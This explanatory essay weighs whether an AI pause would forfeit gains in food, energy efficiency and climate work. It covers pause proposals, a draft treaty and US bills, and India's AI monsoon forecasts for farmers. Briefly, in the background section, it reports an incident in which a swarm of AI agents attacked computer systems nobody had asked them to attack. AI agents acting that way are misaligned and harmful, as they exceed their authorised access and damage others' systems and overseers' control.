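# Would pausing AI research cause net harm through lost benefits in food, resource efficiency and sustainability?

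## The argument and its premises

A pause, or moratorium, on artificial intelligence (AI) is a deliberate halt or delay of some AI activity, most often the training of new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Supporters mainly fear that such models could escape human control or help people do enormous damage. Opponents object that a pause would be hard to enforce, would let authoritarian states take the lead, and would deprive the world of AI's benefits.

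One version of the objection that a pause in AI research would lose benefits concerns food, the efficient use of energy and materials, and the climate. On this view, AI already helps in these fields, or soon will, so much that a pause would leave people worse fed and the planet hotter than they would otherwise be, and this harm would outweigh any gain in safety.

### Why a pause is under debate

The idea of pausing AI research first drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter. The letter asked laboratories to stop training anything "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported that the letter allowed work on existing systems to continue.

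By late 2026 the heads of AI companies had joined the discussion. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much about the risks from them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for wanting one now. AI has begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei says explicitly that he wants slower progress, not a halt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, but doubts that the industry should set its own pace.

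Other people do want a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asking for a pause. In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that American voters want a pause on AI itself. These proposals would stop different things for different lengths of time, so an estimate of the harm from one does not apply to the others.

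### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument needs four claims.

1. AI brings, or soon will bring, large gains in food, resource efficiency and sustainability.
2. A pause would delay or forfeit much of those gains.
3. The electricity, water, land and materials that AI consumes do not cancel them.
4. What remains of the loss is greater than what the pause gains in safety.

A little notation shows how they fit together. Let *G* be the gain that AI would bring in these fields over the years in question, and *f* the fraction of it that a pause would remove. Let *R* be the value of the resources that a pause would save, and *S* the value of the added safety. On these terms a pause does net harm if

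*f* × *G* − *R* > *S*.

The conclusion can fail because of any one of the four quantities. If AI does little for farms or power grids, *G* is small and a pause loses little. If *G* is huge but nearly all of it comes from narrow AI (systems that do one kind of task, such as forecasting weather or sorting waste), a pause on frontier models barely affects it, so *f* is close to zero. If the data centres that a pause would prevent would use as many resources as their AI would save, the left-hand side is zero. And even a sizeable loss can be worth accepting if the pause reduces the chance of catastrophe enough.

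In the inequality, *R* is only the consumption that the pause would avoid, which is less than everything AI consumes, since existing models would presumably keep running. A more severe pause therefore saves more electricity but also forfeits more benefits. Grain, emissions and a probability of human extinction have no natural common measure, so anyone who asserts the final premise has to convert them into one, such as lives, money or welfare. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled a trade-off of this kind for the timing of superintelligence.

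### A crop tool that arrives two years late

Imagine an app that looks at photographs of maize leaves, names the disease and tells the farmer what to do about it. Once in use it saves 100,000 tonnes of grain a year across a region. Without a pause it arrives in 2028, and with one it arrives in 2030. (The figures are invented.)

The opportunity cost of the two-year pause, the benefit given up by choosing one course over another, depends on what else farmers could use in the meantime. With no alternative, the loss would be 100,000 tonnes a year, or 200,000 in total. But farmers would probably have alternatives. Suppose an older, narrow image classifier and visits from agricultural advisers would save 70,000 of those tonnes each year anyway. That saving is the counterfactual, what would have happened without the new app. Only the other 30,000 tonnes a year, 30 per cent of the benefit, would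 need the stronger model, so the total loss would be 60,000 tonnes.

From 2030 farmers have the app with or without the pause, so the loss stops growing. The grain that rotted in 2028 and 2029 is still gone, and the harm may be lasting for families that went short in those years. If the pause instead scared off the investors and the app never came, the region would lose 30,000 tonnes in every year that the app would have been in use. Over twenty years the total would be 600,000 tonnes, ten times the loss from the delay.

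The argument depends heavily on whether a pause would postpone benefits or destroy them, and people who follow the subject closely disagree about this. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. The post attributes AI progress to slow improvements in computer chips and a surge of investment that depends on momentum. If a pause broke that momentum, only the improvements in chips would still drive progress. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear hard to understand. Grace argues that people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable, and that the risk of AI development staying stopped for an extremely long time is low.

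Even if the investment argument is right, it supports a very long delay more than a permanent loss, because chips keep improving. It also applies better to frontier models than to a leaf classifier, which does not need a data centre costing billions. For most farming and energy tools, delay seems the better starting assumption, though if a company runs out of money during a pause, its product is lost too.

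None of this yet shows net harm, because the pause's benefits must be subtracted from its losses. Those benefits include the resources data centres did not use and the dangers that were avoided. The 60,000 tonnes are one item in that calculation. The word "loss" is also disputed, since it treats fast development as normal and the pause as interference. Someone who takes the present world as the baseline could say that the pause withholds an improvement, and most people blame a death from disease on the disease, not on whoever slowed the research. That may matter for who deserves blame, but it does not change the number of tonnes.

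### Who makes the argument

Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning who runs a company selling computer-vision tools, made the argument in 2023 in direct response to the open letter. He called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and pointed to new applications in education, healthcare and food. The argument also depends on better models improving these applications. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, Ng said that a model better than GPT-4 would help all of them. This is an empirical claim, and its truth will vary by application. Each new model may well improve a chatbot that answers farmers' questions, but may not improve a camera that grades fruit.

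In the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, three policy researchers who had just served on a US Chamber of Commerce commission on AI, wrote that AI may have put the world "on the cusp of dramatically lowering" the cost of generating and storing energy. They said AI was already making existing nuclear reactors more efficient, and would be integral to running fusion reactors and critical to better carbon sequestration, which stores carbon dioxide to keep it out of the air. However, their warning about "delaying and foregoing" advances comes in a passage about medicine, and they grant that many of these breakthroughs will take years to develop and adopt in any case. That concession weakens the argument, because if fusion power is waiting on reactors that nobody has built, a six-month pause in training language models might not delay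 it at all.

The most explicit recent statement about food comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Londoño (2026) says that a pause "will stop" unprecedented improvements in agricultural technology that put more food on tables around the world. Londoño supports this with a link to an article about AI on small farms in Kenya. Saying that a pause would stop these improvements is a much stronger claim than saying it would slow them, and it would be true only if the pause covered the tools those farmers already use. Thierer also remains an opponent. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attack the bill as a plan for comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing.

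On climate, the best-known line comes from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. ITPro quotes him as saying that the world will miss its climate goals anyway, "because we're not organized to do it", and "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, argues similarly in TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that collective action will not come quickly enough, so only more technology, some of it made with AI's help, can solve the climate problem. Both claim that the problem will stay unsolved without AI. Their pessimism about politics is slightly at odds with their optimism about AI, because people would still have to agree to pay for and build whatever AI invents.

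A person can believe in the benefits and reject the conclusion, as Hassabis does. Semafor reports that he has called for government oversight of frontier AI research and, potentially, a mandated pause.

Matthew Barnett makes the broadest case. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) argues for speed because of what AI will do for billions of people alive today, through faster medicine, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. Barnett also compares pausing AI now with pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but most of the others came to depend on it. Simple growth models predict that AI able to stand in for human labour would raise economic growth tenfold or more. If they are right, halting AI would come close to halting technological progress in general, including better crops and cheaper clean energy.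 The comparison therefore makes the delayed fraction *f* very large without an assessment of particular farm tools. But it requires those growth models to be roughly right and the pause to be long, since a six-month pause on electricity in 1880 would have had little lasting effect.

People with influence over AI policy often leave out food and climate when they explain what would be lost in a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the "great benefits" of AI as one of three reasons a pause is undesirable, and opens by listing them: medicine, science, poverty reduction and the quality of human life. Even if the argument about food and energy fails completely, the loss of medical benefits could still be enough to make the case against a pause.

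Some people who work on food praise AI without mentioning a pause. The World Economic Forum's *AI can be harnessed to protect nature and strengthen food security* describes work by the Nature Conservancy and a Microsoft laboratory to monitor tuna fishing, track the spread of climate-friendly rice growing in India and map flooded cropland in Kenya. This is good evidence that AI has uses in food systems. But the article also says that "we have the tools" already, and a pause on new frontier models is least likely to take away tools that already exist.

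### The main replies

To the promise of large gains, Elsayed-Ali (2025) replies that Silicon Valley's forecasts, among them Altman's talk of "fixing the climate", are wildly optimistic.

People who dispute that a pause would lose those gains usually answer that existing models and narrow systems would continue, as proposed in the 2023 letter, and that people have hardly begun to use them.

The linguist Emily Bender objected in 2023 to AI's "profligate use of energy resources". Elsayed-Ali notes that Google's and Microsoft's emissions have risen steeply while both companies advertise AI as helping sustainability. Marcus writes in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large financial stake in the companies that would profit from the bet.

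Some of the people this argument is meant to serve disagree with it. Schlosberg and Jones (2026) count advanced AI among the threats to the planet in *It’s Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*, written for Food & Water Watch, which campaigns for safe food, clean water and a livable climate. *Pennsylvania Farm Bureau calls for data center moratorium* (Partsch, 2026) reports that the bureau wants a temporary moratorium on data centres while their effects on farmland and rural communities are studied. The farmers' request concerns buildings and land, and does not necessarily imply any view on how capable AI should become.

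The reply on safety grounds is that stopping AI too little would do far more harm than stopping it too much. Grace calls the harm from stopping too much "minuscule" by comparison. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. A slowdown that long might reduce the risk far more than the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, but it would also put far more of the benefits at risk.

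## What a pause would stop and what would continue

The fraction *f* of AI's benefits that a pause would remove depends first on what the pause covers, and proposals vary widely. Anthropic has delayed one training run by at least six weeks. Some researchers want a worldwide halt to frontier training for decades. One bill in the US Congress would stop data centre construction but would not directly limit the models inside them.

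### Pauses by the companies

The 2023 open letter called on companies to pause training voluntarily. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium, in a passage that Senator Sanders later quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The leading labs continued training. The letter did not cover existing models or narrow AI, so it needed no exemptions.

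Two companies independently paused training in 2026. Sam Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that customers keep the current models. More than 100 technical staff are moving from frontier work to alignment, which aims to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well matter to Anthropic's rivals. A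 farmer who uses today's models loses nothing now, but Anthropic's next model will probably arrive at least six weeks later than it would have.

Amodei also wants legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among his principles a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes four ways to slow a frontier company that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested. The company could temporarily stop improving its frontier models and use all its chips to serve customers. It could reserve minimum shares of its computing power, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, which would leave 5 per cent for making models more capable. It could do its AI research with models that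 lag the newest by, say, nine months. Or outside assessors could cap the existential risk it creates, perhaps at 1 per cent a month. All four apply to a frontier company's own chips and models, so none restricts an outside firm that builds narrow AI.

### Bans by treaty or law

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt frontier AI because it fears human extinction.

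The draft measures training runs in arithmetic operations (FLOP). It would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP or adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing one, but existing models could keep running. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, though smaller runs could go ahead without it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the 10²⁴ limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and requires any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a monitored facility.

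Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sketch a looser plan from the same institute. (Peter Barnett, not the Matthew Barnett who argues for speed.) A pause of months to years would lead into a worldwide moratorium that could last decades or centuries. Some work would continue, such as narrow AI for problems in biology and medicine, and the list of permitted work would grow as people came to understand AI systems better. They leave open what else should be on the list, as one of about 400 research questions. They also warn that inspectors may find it hard to tell dangerous AI activity from benign activity, because both use the same infrastructure.

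The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before anyone deployed them. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than most people do, who use the word to mean something far beyond human ability. In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

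The bill also covers systems that fall outside its definition of superintelligence. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile reading in the libertarian magazine Reason. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

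The U.S. Senate text of Sanders's earlier bill, from March 2026, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws on the safety of AI products, workers' share of the gains, and data centres' effects on electricity bills, the climate and their neighbours. It would also ban exporting computing hardware to countries without comparable laws if the hardware is for AI data centres or for training or running AI "at scale". The Pennsylvania Farm Bureau's proposed moratorium also concerns construction.

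| Proposal | Training of new frontier models | Use of existing models | Narrow AI | Chips and data centres | Duration | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Stops above GPT-4's level | Continues | Continues | No limits | At least six months | None needed |
| Anthropic's delay | One company's next model waits | Continues | Continues | No limits | At least six weeks | None needed |
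| AI Futures Project's options | Stops or slows, depending on the option | Continues, in some options with more chips | Continues outside the frontier companies | Rules on how a company divides its chips | A temporary pause, or standing rules | None described |
| Draft treaty | Stops above 10²⁴ FLOP | Continues, with a cap on further training | Free below 10²² FLOP, needs approval above it | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s | Possibly decades | Safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology, and others that officials judge safe |
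| Long-term moratorium | Stops worldwide | Continues where the risk is minimal | Continues in biology and medicine, with more to follow | Controls on chips, details open | Years to centuries | Possibly one secure international project |
| Superintelligence ban bill | Pauses until federal rules exist; superintelligence never resumes | Illegal for any model with a precursor trait | Continues unless it has a precursor trait | Export controls as a policy goal | Permanent ban, open-ended pause | None in the sponsors' summary |
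| Data centre moratorium bill | Continues on existing sites | Continues on existing sites | Continues on existing sites | No building or upgrading; export limits | Until Congress ends it | None |

### Where food and energy appear

None of the exemptions these authors and sponsors describe mentions farming or energy. Plant disease and crop breeding are presumably biology, so Barnett and Scher's moratorium would probably permit narrow AI for them, but that reasoning doesn't cover a program that forecasts demand on a power grid. Under the draft treaty, the head of the coalition's technical body could exempt farming or energy as "activities deemed safe", but the United States or China could veto the decision.

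Climate is one of the reasons for the moratorium in the data centre bill, which requires that new centres not worsen climate change. The bill mentions food only once, in Bill Gates's prediction that humans would no longer be needed for jobs such as growing food.

Most narrow AI is small enough to stay below the limits, so it would not need an exemption. One exception is ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, which took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Anyone who wanted to build a similar model to design enzymes for farming or recycling would have to ask for permission.

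### How a frontier pause could slow narrow AI

Most of these pause proposals would not prohibit narrow AI. But its developers share chips, methods, software and investors with the frontier companies, so a rule written for one group can easily restrict the other.

A pause would affect research on food, resource efficiency and sustainability most directly through controls on chips. Scher and colleagues give three eight-chip H100 servers in one building and "every supercomputer" as examples of clusters that need monitoring. A university group that trains weather models on such a cluster could continue, but with added inconvenience and expense. It would have to register its machines, might have to move them, and would need approval for each transfer.

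The data centre bill could do more damage. Its definition covers any site above 20 megawatts with liquid-cooled equipment, whether or not the site runs AI. The largest scientific supercomputers, including some that model the climate, fit that description, so a laboratory could not upgrade one during the moratorium. Demand for computing would keep growing while American capacity did not, and everyone who rents computing power could pay more. The export ban would apply to countries such as Kenya and India unless they passed comparable laws. The bill does not define "at scale", so a chip supplier could not be sure whether a national crop-advice service counts.

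Narrow AI also uses methods that researchers invented for general models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed for a given capability about sevenfold. Their proposed treaty would restrict research into similar improvements, and any run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI" but accept that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". A better design for weather models could therefore be off limits if it would also work for language models.

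Badly drawn definitions create a similar problem. Scher and colleagues call their own definition of AI "possibly too broad" because it might include obviously safe systems, such as spellcheck and image recognition, that it should not cover. In practice, the FLOP limits would protect small systems, at least at first.

Any fixed limit goes out of date, though. By another estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, matching GPT-4 now takes less than a fiftieth of the computation it took in March 2023, so the open letter's limit, had it become law, would now affect much smaller developers. A limit in FLOP instead lets more capable models through each year, which puts pressure on the regulator to lower it, and each reduction brings more narrow systems under supervision.

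General coding agents, models that write and run software with little supervision, may now be the most important link between frontier AI and work on food and resource efficiency. A small company that makes irrigation software can use one to clean its data and to write and test its programs. If a pause freezes frontier models, the company keeps its current agent but doesn't get a better one. If the law bans the agent itself, work on the irrigation software slows down, even though nobody meant to restrict it. Reason reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research and development. The irrigation company would probably see a smaller speedup from its agent, because it has to wait for growing seasons and field trials.

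A pause could reduce or increase investment in companies that apply AI. Scher and colleagues expect their treaty to impose costs on industry and financial markets, and a slump in AI shares could reduce funding for farming start-ups. But investors who can no longer fund the next frontier model might fund companies that apply existing models instead. It seems hard to predict which effect would be larger, though a pause of a few weeks would probably cause neither.

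### What a pause could free

A frontier pause would also release chips and people. How much of this reached farming or energy would depend on the rules.

Gan's model assumes a hypothetical frontier company that normally uses half of its computing power to make models more capable, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. If the company paused and used all its chips for customers, their share would more than double. With minimums of 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, the customers' share would rise by more than half. If the freed chips went to safety research instead, which Gan also considers, customers would get nothing extra at first.

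More capacity for customers should mean lower prices and shorter waits. But that capacity would go to whoever paid for it, and people who model crops and power grids are presumably a small part of that market, so they would probably get only a small share of the benefit. The benefit also depends on the company continuing to run its data centres at full capacity during the pause.

Anthropic reassigned 100 or more staff to alignment, and Rojas mentions none who moved to agriculture. That is unsurprising, since the company plans to resume training in January and has good reason to keep its researchers. A ban lasting decades would be different, because thousands of specialists would need other work. Barnett and Scher suggest studying how governments gave former Soviet scientists incentives not to work on nuclear technology. A government could similarly pay AI researchers to work on crop breeding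 or grid planning, but a pause alone would not fund this.

### Two projects under two proposals

A crop-disease classifier might be trained on 100,000 photographs of leaves and only identify crop diseases. A general research agent can read papers, write code and plan experiments on almost any subject, and a plant-breeding institute might use it to look for drought-tolerant wheat.

Under the draft treaty the classifier is clearly legal. Training a mid-sized image model takes roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per picture. If the developer shows it each photograph 100 times, the total is

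100,000 × 100 × 2.5 × 10¹⁰ = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Inspectors would become involved at 10²² FLOP, which is 40,000 times the compute needed to train this classifier. Even if the coalition cut that threshold threefold every year to keep up with better algorithms, it would take more than nine years to cover the classifier. One H100 could train it in well under an hour, so the rules on clusters would not apply either.

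The draft treaty would restrict the agent more. If the agent already exists, the institute may keep using it and improve its prompts and tools, because the draft's list of restricted methods covers only those that change the trained model. A new agent trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal without an exemption. An exemption looks unlikely, since the treaty is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, and an agent that can plan wheat experiments can probably plan machine-learning experiments too.

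By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, an updated draft of the treaty might set stricter terms for the institute to keep even its existing agent. They wrote in 2025 that if AI able to substantially automate AI development already existed, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Amodei now says that AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors.

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the classifier should again be legal, because it cannot match people across a broad range of tasks and does not plausibly automate AI research. The agent is much more likely to be illegal than under the treaty, because the bill applies to what a system can do, regardless of how its owner uses it. If the agent could automate AI research, the institute could not possess it, even to study wheat. A court might read "automate" narrowly, but the sponsors have said that today's models "can automate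 research to build smarter AI", and Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the models frontier labs have now.

This could also affect the classifier's developers, even though their own product would stay legal under both the treaty and the bill. If they rely on a general agent of that kind to write their software, they could keep using it under the treaty as drafted, but under the bill they would have to write the code themselves or with a weaker model.

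## What AI contributes to food and farming

The first premise is that AI brings large gains. For food, the best evidence comes from weather forecasts, especially a programme in India that texted AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers in 2025. Evidence on other uses is thinner, and much of it comes from the companies and governments that run the tools.

### How India built its forecast

A farmer who depends on rain does best to sow just after the monsoon arrives, because a longer season usually gives a bigger harvest. But the first rain sometimes stops, and the dry spell kills the seedlings. A few weeks' notice of when lasting rain will begin would help the farmer time the sowing and make earlier decisions, such as how much seed to buy or whether to look for work in a city that year.

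Most Indian farmers had no such notice. The India Meteorological Department predicts weeks ahead when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south. But Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, point out that this date correlates little with when the rains start elsewhere. The department forecast the monsoon's progress across the rest of the country only one to three days ahead.

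AI weather models have made longer-range local forecasts affordable. A conventional model calculates the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. An AI model learns from decades of weather records to predict how the atmosphere will change over about six hours, then builds on each prediction to make the next until it reaches the day being forecast. Once trained, some of these models can run on a desktop computer, according to *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) by the Innovation Commission, a group based at the University of Chicago.

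Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026, *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*) compared how well six AI models and a leading conventional model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) predicted the onset of the monsoon. They started from a definition of onset that matters for planting: the first five-day wet spell with at least as much rain as is typical locally and no ten-day dry spell in the following 30 days. For the comparison, they replaced the dry-spell condition with a simpler rule based on the usual onset date in Kerala. The baseline forecast was the average onset date in past years.

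Onset happens once a year, and most of the models were trained on weather data from 1979 to about 2018. That left roughly six recent seasons for a fair test, so the researchers also ran the openly available models on the years 1965 to 1978.

In forecasts up to 15 days ahead, most models had an average error in India's central monsoon zone about two days smaller than the historical average did. Beyond 15 days, most were no better than the historical average or slightly worse, though a few still had some skill up to about three weeks ahead. No model was best throughout, and the conventional model was competitive with the AI models. The University of Chicago announced that the two models it selected "consistently outperformed other AI and conventional models". The paper doesn't support so strong a claim, since Masiwal and colleagues say the sample is too small for a definitive ranking.

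They chose the models partly on practical grounds. Google DeepMind's GenCast did well but needed about a hundred times as much computing as the others. FuXi sometimes predicted no monsoon for an entire summer. That left ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physics with a neural network.

Even these two were not good enough alone. Aitken and colleagues argue that a forecast should beat what a farmer already knows, including whether the rains have started. Suppose it is 26 June in a region around 18°N and they haven't. The historical record gives a 9 per cent chance that they will start in the coming week, because in most years they would have started already. Someone who can see that the fields are dry should work out

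P(onset next week, given none so far) = P(onset next week) ÷ P(no onset so far),

which comes to 42 per cent. (The two figures imply that the rains start later than 26 June in about a fifth of years.) Beyond a week ahead, the AI models by themselves did not reliably beat this simple correction.

The researchers therefore used a regression to combine the corrected historical record with the two AI models' rainfall predictions, weighting each source by its past accuracy at each forecast range. For the coming week, the combined forecast scored about 25 per cent better than the plain historical average and about 15 per cent better than a farmer's forecast that takes into account that it isn't raining. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, some advantage remained four weeks ahead.

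The "AI forecast" relies heavily on more than a century of rain-gauge readings and on traditional statistics. Aitken and colleagues say that the blend could also include a conventional model. Blending requires rerunning decades of past seasons on the exact version of a model that will make the real forecast, and the advantage of AI models is that anyone can do this quickly.

### The 2025 season and after

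In 2025 the monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, and the press expected an early season everywhere. Five days later the rains stopped advancing north for more than two weeks. Masiwal and colleagues show that both AI models, run from weather conditions on 20 May, had predicted the early burst of rain and then a dry period of almost three weeks over much of central India. According to the Innovation Commission, no other forecast gave farmers guidance on the pause. A farmer who had sown because of the news from Kerala could have lost the seed.

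The agriculture ministry sent weekly text messages in five languages to farmers in 13 states. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* gives the number of recipients as 38,845,214. The state of Odisha reached about a million more with recorded voice messages. The Innovation Commission puts the cost per farmer at under half a US cent for messaging and about 2.7 cents in total, including forecasting and testing the wording. The whole programme therefore cost roughly $1 million.

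Some of the messages came too late. Aitken and colleagues divided the target area into large grid squares, 28 of which received forecasts. In seven of these, the rains had begun by the farming definition before any message went out, so the forecasts were little use to farmers there. In five more, one message went out one to three days after onset because the ministry kept sending forecasts until the Meteorological Department declared the monsoon's arrival. The researchers reasonably exclude these late forecasts when they score the model's accuracy, since the model did not cause the delays.

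Officials later telephoned farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, and between 31 and 52 per cent said they had changed their plans because of the forecast. The Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026), a government publication, lists changes to land preparation, sowing times, and the choice of crops and inputs. These figures are self-reported, and without a comparison group of similar farmers who got no message, it is impossible to tell how many would have changed their plans anyway. The figures also do not show whether harvests increased.

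The government planned to bring the system in-house for 2026. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* reports that the government intended to add physics-based models from the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology, which had also predicted local onset well. This change would make the best-known AI forecast for farmers somewhat less dependent on AI.

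The Meteorological Department forecast that the 2026 monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, 2026). It arrived about five days after the forecast's four-day margin of error had ended (Deccan Chronicle, *Monsoon*, 2026). By late June, rainfall was 43 per cent below normal and officials considered 315 districts vulnerable (Srivastava, *43% Less Rain*, 2026). The forecast that missed was the traditional one for Kerala, so it is not evidence against the local AI forecasts. But even a correct drought forecast is of limited use to a farmer without irrigation. Saha and colleagues name limited irrigation, weak local advice and shifting rain as threats to crops such as pulses and oilseeds.

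*India's AI monsoon predictions 'inspire investment'* (2025), an article on the science news site SciDev.Net, describes plans to extend such forecasts to 30 countries by 2027. In the article, Arun Shanker, a plant physiologist at an Indian government institute, says the messages should include soil moisture and heat stress, and warns that a wrong early call can make farmers lose their seedlings and part of the season. *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction* (Gupta, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) supports his warning, finding that both AI and conventional models are overconfident about false starts to the monsoon.

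### Trials of weather forecasts

Better evidence on whether forecasts help comes from randomized trials, in which researchers randomly choose who receives them. The Innovation Commission counts six rigorous trials and says farmers changed their practices in five. In Pakistan, farmers who received forecasts were less likely to irrigate or spray pesticide when heavy rain was coming. In Benin, forecasts sent by text message cut labour costs and raised yields. The exception was Maharashtra, in India, where farmers got up to a hundred messages a month about prices, crops and weather, and may have stopped noticing the forecasts.

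Four of the five trials that measured the benefit in dollars found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer, from higher profits or lower costs. The top of that range is uncertain, because the Commission describes a Colombian estimate of more than $103 in saved labour as imprecise. In a trial in Odisha, weather-based farm advice raised profits by $4.50 to $13 on average, and by $30 to $47 where there had been too much rain.

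The fifth trial is the closest to India's programme. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues randomly assigned 250 villages in Telangana to receive a monsoon forecast, an offer of insurance or neither. Farmers who learned that the season would be longer than they had expected planted more land and spent 34 per cent more before the harvest, while those who learned it would be shorter cut back. Food consumption rose by 7 per cent.

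That last result is encouraging but ambiguous evidence that AI feeds people. A farmer who plants less in a bad year saves money and may be much better off, but grows no extra food. These trials mostly measure costs, profits and welfare. Improvements in these are good reasons to send forecasts, but they are hard to convert into tonnes of grain.

Aitken and colleagues argue that profits in a single season are a poor test of a forecast's value, and would rather measure whether farmers change their decisions. A cautious farmer may sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed and accept a lower average yield in return for the protection. If farmers understand the forecast correctly, a changed decision suggests that it was useful to them. But it doesn't show how large the gain was, which is what matters in judging the harm from a pause.

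Most of these trials did not test AI. Their forecasts came from conventional or statistical methods, and several of the studies appeared before 2022, when AI models first matched conventional ones. The Telangana trial used a forecast from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, not one of the models that India used in 2025. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, says this forecast predicts about 40 days ahead and would have been right in about 73 per cent of the past fifty years. It had been right in each of the last ten, so the trial probably shows the benefit of a correct forecast. The average gain over many years should be smaller, because the forecast would mislead people in roughly one year in four.

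One trial in the Commission's survey did use machine learning. In the Indian state of Bihar, Google's flood forecasts, two to four days ahead, helped households prepare and cut their medical costs by 30 per cent. For farming, the case for AI is that farmers benefit from good forecasts and that AI makes those forecasts cheaper and more widely available. There is decent evidence for both claims. But AI's benefit is only the improvement over the forecasts farmers would otherwise have received. In 2024, before the AI programme, the ministry sent forecasts to 9.45 million farmers, according to *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* by Precision Development (PxD), a nonprofit that advises farmers by phone. Only 850,000 of those farmers got a date for the monsoon, while the rest got a forecast of total rainfall.

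### A hundredfold return and doubled incomes

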